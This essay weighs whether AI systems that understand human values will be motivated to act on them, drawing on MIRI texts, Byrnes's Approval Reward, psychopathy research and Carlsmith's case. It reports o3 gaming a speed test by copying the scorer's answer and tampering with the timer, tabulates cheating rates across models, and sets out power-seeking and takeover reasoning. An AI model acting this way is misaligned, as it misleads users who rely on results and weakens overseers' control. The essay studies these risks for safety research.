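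1a3orn seems right about behaviour in situations that developers can set up and judge, and Bensinger seems right about the motives behind that behaviour. Neither argument shows how often training produces a system with a hidden goal. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. This is a fair question, because we can't infer how a network makes decisions from knowing that it learned by predicting text.

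### What the older texts support

MIRI's older writings clearly distinguish understanding from motivation. The summary of Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended. MIRI's 2017 research agenda likewise says that developers must deliberately build a system to pursue their intended goals, however well it can work out what those goals are.

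The same writers also treated specification as a serious problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey had left many things he cared about out of the broom's objective. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an earlier MIRI paper, considers a future AI whose goals take the form of a function that assigns values to states of affairs, rather than an agent that learns by maximising reward. Someone would have to supply that function, and Arbital lists the complexity of human values as a central difficulty in doing so.

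MIRI may have worried so much about specification because it expected machines to master language very late. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another writer's remark that controlling Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that remark was right, a machine that could answer questions about human values would soon be too powerful to question safely. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI.

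The texts therefore support Barnett's claim that MIRI expected both specification and motivation to be hard, and specification now looks easier than it did. They don't support the popular version of his argument, in which MIRI thought machines would never understand us. The more of the difficulty pessimists had assigned to specification, the more hopeful they should now be. Soares estimates that choosing something worth pursuing is less than 20% of the problem, so he could accept most of what Barnett says and remain nearly as worried as before.

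### A model's judgement as the training target

Barnett thinks that progress on specification can also help developers build a system that behaves well. He suggests something like the following:

1. Ask a capable language model how good or bad an outcome is.
2. Use its answers as the reward function for training an agent.
3. Find a way to make sure that what the agent learns to pursue carries over to new situations.

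He thinks this general strategy has a better than even chance of producing safe AI at about the human level, provided that someone solves the third step, which contains most of what worries MIRI. But if the strategy works, nobody has to write down human values, and developers can concentrate on making the agent pursue them.

One critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks the telephone has solved alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and evaluate each plan as it forms. This is a good answer about convenience, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the system would act on the model's judgments.

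Soares objects instead that the hard part of specifying values is finding goals that stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. He doesn't think ordinary people can do this directly either. He says it was never hard to work out that, for example, someone should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett thinks this standard is too high. In Yudkowsky's story about the burning building, the wish fails because it omits things that any ordinary person would have mentioned, and GPT-4 would mention them too.

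A search over many plans can turn rare mistakes into common ones, which is why Soares might need a higher standard. Suppose the judging model gives top marks to one terrible plan in a million. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering such a plan. One that considers ten million has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

and if it chooses the plan with the highest score, it may well choose a terrible one. The judge is equally accurate in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreeing with people about ordinary cases isn't enough for a judge that a powerful agent is trying to satisfy.

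*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* contains an example of this. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost never allows a future in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes them. The button was meant to detect outcomes the user would regret, but a future in which the user dies before pressing it also satisfies the rule. Similarly, an agent might come across text that makes the judging model give a high score to something harmful. If the agent has learned to pursue high scores, it has a reason to use that text.

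Barnett accepts that a specification as good as a person's could go wrong in strange ways if a superintelligence pushed it to extremes. He hopes that large numbers of well-behaved human-level systems would help people solve that problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

### Why good motives seem to come with understanding

If you learn that a joke has hurt a friend, you usually want to stop telling it. The wish follows the knowledge so quickly that the two can seem like one thing. In December 2025, Steven Byrnes proposed an explanation of this that would also explain why people disagree so much about alignment. He thinks the brain contains an innate source of reward for other people's approval, which he calls *Approval Reward*. It would work roughly like this:

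1. You show a friend something you have made, and she smiles. Because you are paying attention to her and she to you, her pleasure is rewarding. If she had frowned, it would have been unpleasant.
2. Your brain learns to expect this reward when you do things that she would like.
3. Imagining her reaction can also set off the reward, so you feel some of it when she isn't there.
4. You come to feel proud of living up to standards that your friends and heroes respect, even if nobody will find out.

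Byrnes thinks this may happen thousands of times a day, so people hardly notice it. He thinks someone saving up for a car, for example, is usually enjoying it already, because she is proud of her plan and imagines telling her friends, though we might describe her as accepting something unpleasant now for a benefit later. Deference would feel natural for a similar reason. If someone hates the way you are trying to help him, his displeasure is unpleasant for you too, so you look for another way.

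An engineer wouldn't get the same result just by rewarding a robot for good behaviour. Byrnes expects that if she secretly pressed a reward button whenever she saw the robot follow a rule, it would learn to want her to notice it following rules, which would give it a reason to deceive her. Approval Reward is different because it responds partly to what a person is thinking, so your brain can reward or punish you for thoughts your friends can't see.

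Byrnes hypothesises that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the reward, but he says the details are unsettled. One reader suggested that people may simply learn that asking what their community would approve of is a good rule of thumb, which wouldn't require a special circuit. Another complained that an idea that explains both kindness and saving for a car can be stretched to explain almost anything. That criticism seems fair until someone says which behaviour would count against the theory. It is much safer to claim only that people have some strong social motives, whatever produces them, and that a machine won't have those motives just because it can describe them.

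The implications for AI depend on how developers build it. Byrnes thinks language models show some of the effects of Approval Reward because they learn to imitate people who have it, but he doesn't know whether those effects will last as models become more powerful. He expects the most capable future systems to have more in common with MuZero, a program that taught itself board games and video games by reinforcement learning, than with language models (*Foom & Doom 2*, 2025). Such a system would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

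Today's leading models fall somewhere in between, because pretraining teaches them to imitate people and reinforcement learning then rewards them for results. On Byrnes's account, we might expect these models to describe human standards fluently, follow those standards much of the time, and depart from them where training has rewarded something else.

### People who know right from wrong and do wrong anyway

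Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is very weak in sociopaths, as is a similar reward for other people's happiness. Researchers more often study psychopathy, a condition that involves a lack of empathy and remorse. If psychopaths know what is right and don't care, they are a human example of understanding values without being motivated to act on them.

The evidence is mixed. In 1995, James Blair asked patients in British secure hospitals about moral violations, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most children can distinguish between the two by about four, but the ten psychopaths, unlike the other patients, treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral violations. This suggested that they lacked some moral knowledge, though Blair suspected that they were trying to make a good impression.

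In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a list of acts and told them that people consider exactly half of the acts wrong even when no rule forbids them. The prisoners had to say which half, so they couldn't make themselves look good by calling everything wrong. Those with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, although some particular psychopathic traits were associated with worse performance. In 2018, Julia Marshall and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgements. Psychopathy therefore doesn't seem to be mainly a failure to know what other people consider wrong.

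Brain damage can widen the gap between understanding values and acting on them. A patient known as EVR was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain when he was 35. He then lost his savings in a reckless business venture and went through two divorces. When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him, he could still suggest solutions to social problems, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as most people. He had lost much of his ability to act on this knowledge, though his bad decisions hurt him as much as anyone.

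Damage in infancy has a different effect. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the same region before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes but lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Two cases are weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that children need working social emotions to learn morality, and that adults can keep what they learned even if those emotions later fail.

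In people, knowledge of right and wrong usually comes with motivation to act on it, which may be partly because the same emotions help produce both. A language model learns about right and wrong from text, apparently without needing those emotions. It could therefore acquire the knowledge without the motivation, so human development is a poor reason to expect the two to develop together in a machine.

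### Agents that cheat

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported clear cases of models acting against users' wishes, even though they could describe those wishes. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of cheating fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

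OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly different tasks. METR suggested that this might be partly because the research tasks let the model see exactly how it would be scored.

Older examples of reward hacking don't show a gap between understanding and action. The simulated claw that blocked the camera's view of a ball had no concept of what the judges wanted, so better understanding might have helped. o3, however, could state what the user wanted when asked directly. This doesn't show that it was considering the user's wishes while it worked, only that having the knowledge somewhere in the network was not enough to keep it from reward hacking.

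In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found that some AI agents cheated much more often than others. The last column shows each agent's chance of cheating at least once in ten runs, assuming the risk is the same and independent in every run.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten runs |
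|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Differences in understanding are unlikely to explain most of this, since any of these models could probably say that a user who asks for working software doesn't want faked test results. This is an inference, because the cheating rates don't measure understanding, but METR's results make it a reasonable one. So a model can know what a user wants and still not do it, and how often this happens varies between models.

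The evidence partly supports both sides. o3's cheating shows that Davis was wrong to expect good behaviour to follow from understanding without further difficulty. But a pessimist who thinks developers can't influence how models use their understanding has to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than 1% of Gray Swan's runs. Even Google's two models differed by a factor of almost eight in the same tests. The rates alone don't show whether the difference comes from the models' size, their training or something else.

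A low rate also doesn't show why an agent behaves well. The agent may have learned to do what users want, or only to avoid the kinds of cheating its developers knew how to catch.

### The optimists' strongest case

Pessimists expect a network's motives to be strange even when its behaviour is good. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that trained minds will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal" instead of what their developers intended. He again compares them to people, who don't want what evolution selected them for.

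Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, gives the best reply in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors want to pass on their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness are during pretraining, before developers shape its behaviour. This makes it more likely that those concepts will become part of its motives, though he agrees that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it.

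Carlsmith also thinks pessimists count the evidence unevenly. Quite basic post-training has produced models that usually behave well, including in many situations that differ from their training. If a chatbot's threats to a user are evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of such threats should be evidence that it is easier. He adds that when models have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. The cheating that METR found fits this description, which is somewhat reassuring, but it could still harm users who relied on the results.

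Carlsmith's more important argument is that safe AI may not need human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking largely of systems that try to shape the long-term future, and Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous in a system that pursued them without limit. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system can judge its own actions instead of calculating what would be best for the world. For example, a system with a rule against lying refuses to lie even when one lie would prevent it from telling five later. A rule like this doesn't require a complete account of human values.

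He compares this to programs that recognise images. Changes to a picture that no person would notice can fool them, so they don't see as we do, but they are still reliable enough for many purposes. In the same way, an assistant might have very odd reasons for refusing to steal a password, and its users would be safe as long as it refused every time it had the chance to steal one.

Carlsmith breaks down an AI's incentive to seize power into four parts: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how much more it could get with power, how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failing. Suppose success would be worth 10 points more to it than doing its job, failure would cost it 5, and its dislike of the method counts for 3. If it has a 30% chance of success, the attempt is worth

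0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 − 3 = −3.5

so it does its job. If success is 99% certain, the same calculation gives about 6.9, and it makes the attempt. Its motives are identical in both cases. The numbers are invented, but they show why he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares go too quickly from "the AI has some use for power" to "the AI takes over". They usually imagine a system so dominant that success is nearly free. Developers can make success less likely by restricting what a system can do, as well as by training it to dislike the methods.

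The calculation also shows that Carlsmith's plan could fail if a capable system finds a way to take control that its rules don't cover. Its dislike of lying, for example, would then no longer count against the attempt. He regards this as a serious problem, especially for a system with many possible ways to take control. He adds that strange motives would make it harder for people to predict which situations will cause trouble.

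Good behaviour so far may also be misleading. Bostrom warned in 2014 that AI might seem safer as it became more intelligent, up to the point where it became dangerous. He imagined a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, but later it discovers that it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. It never deceived anyone, so no test for deception would have caught it earlier. Barnett replies that today's language models show no sign of working towards a takeover and that this should count as some evidence, even if it can't settle what a much more capable system would do.

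Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which he wants to use for research on making their successors safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power if their motives are strange. If people ever have to depend on this, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.
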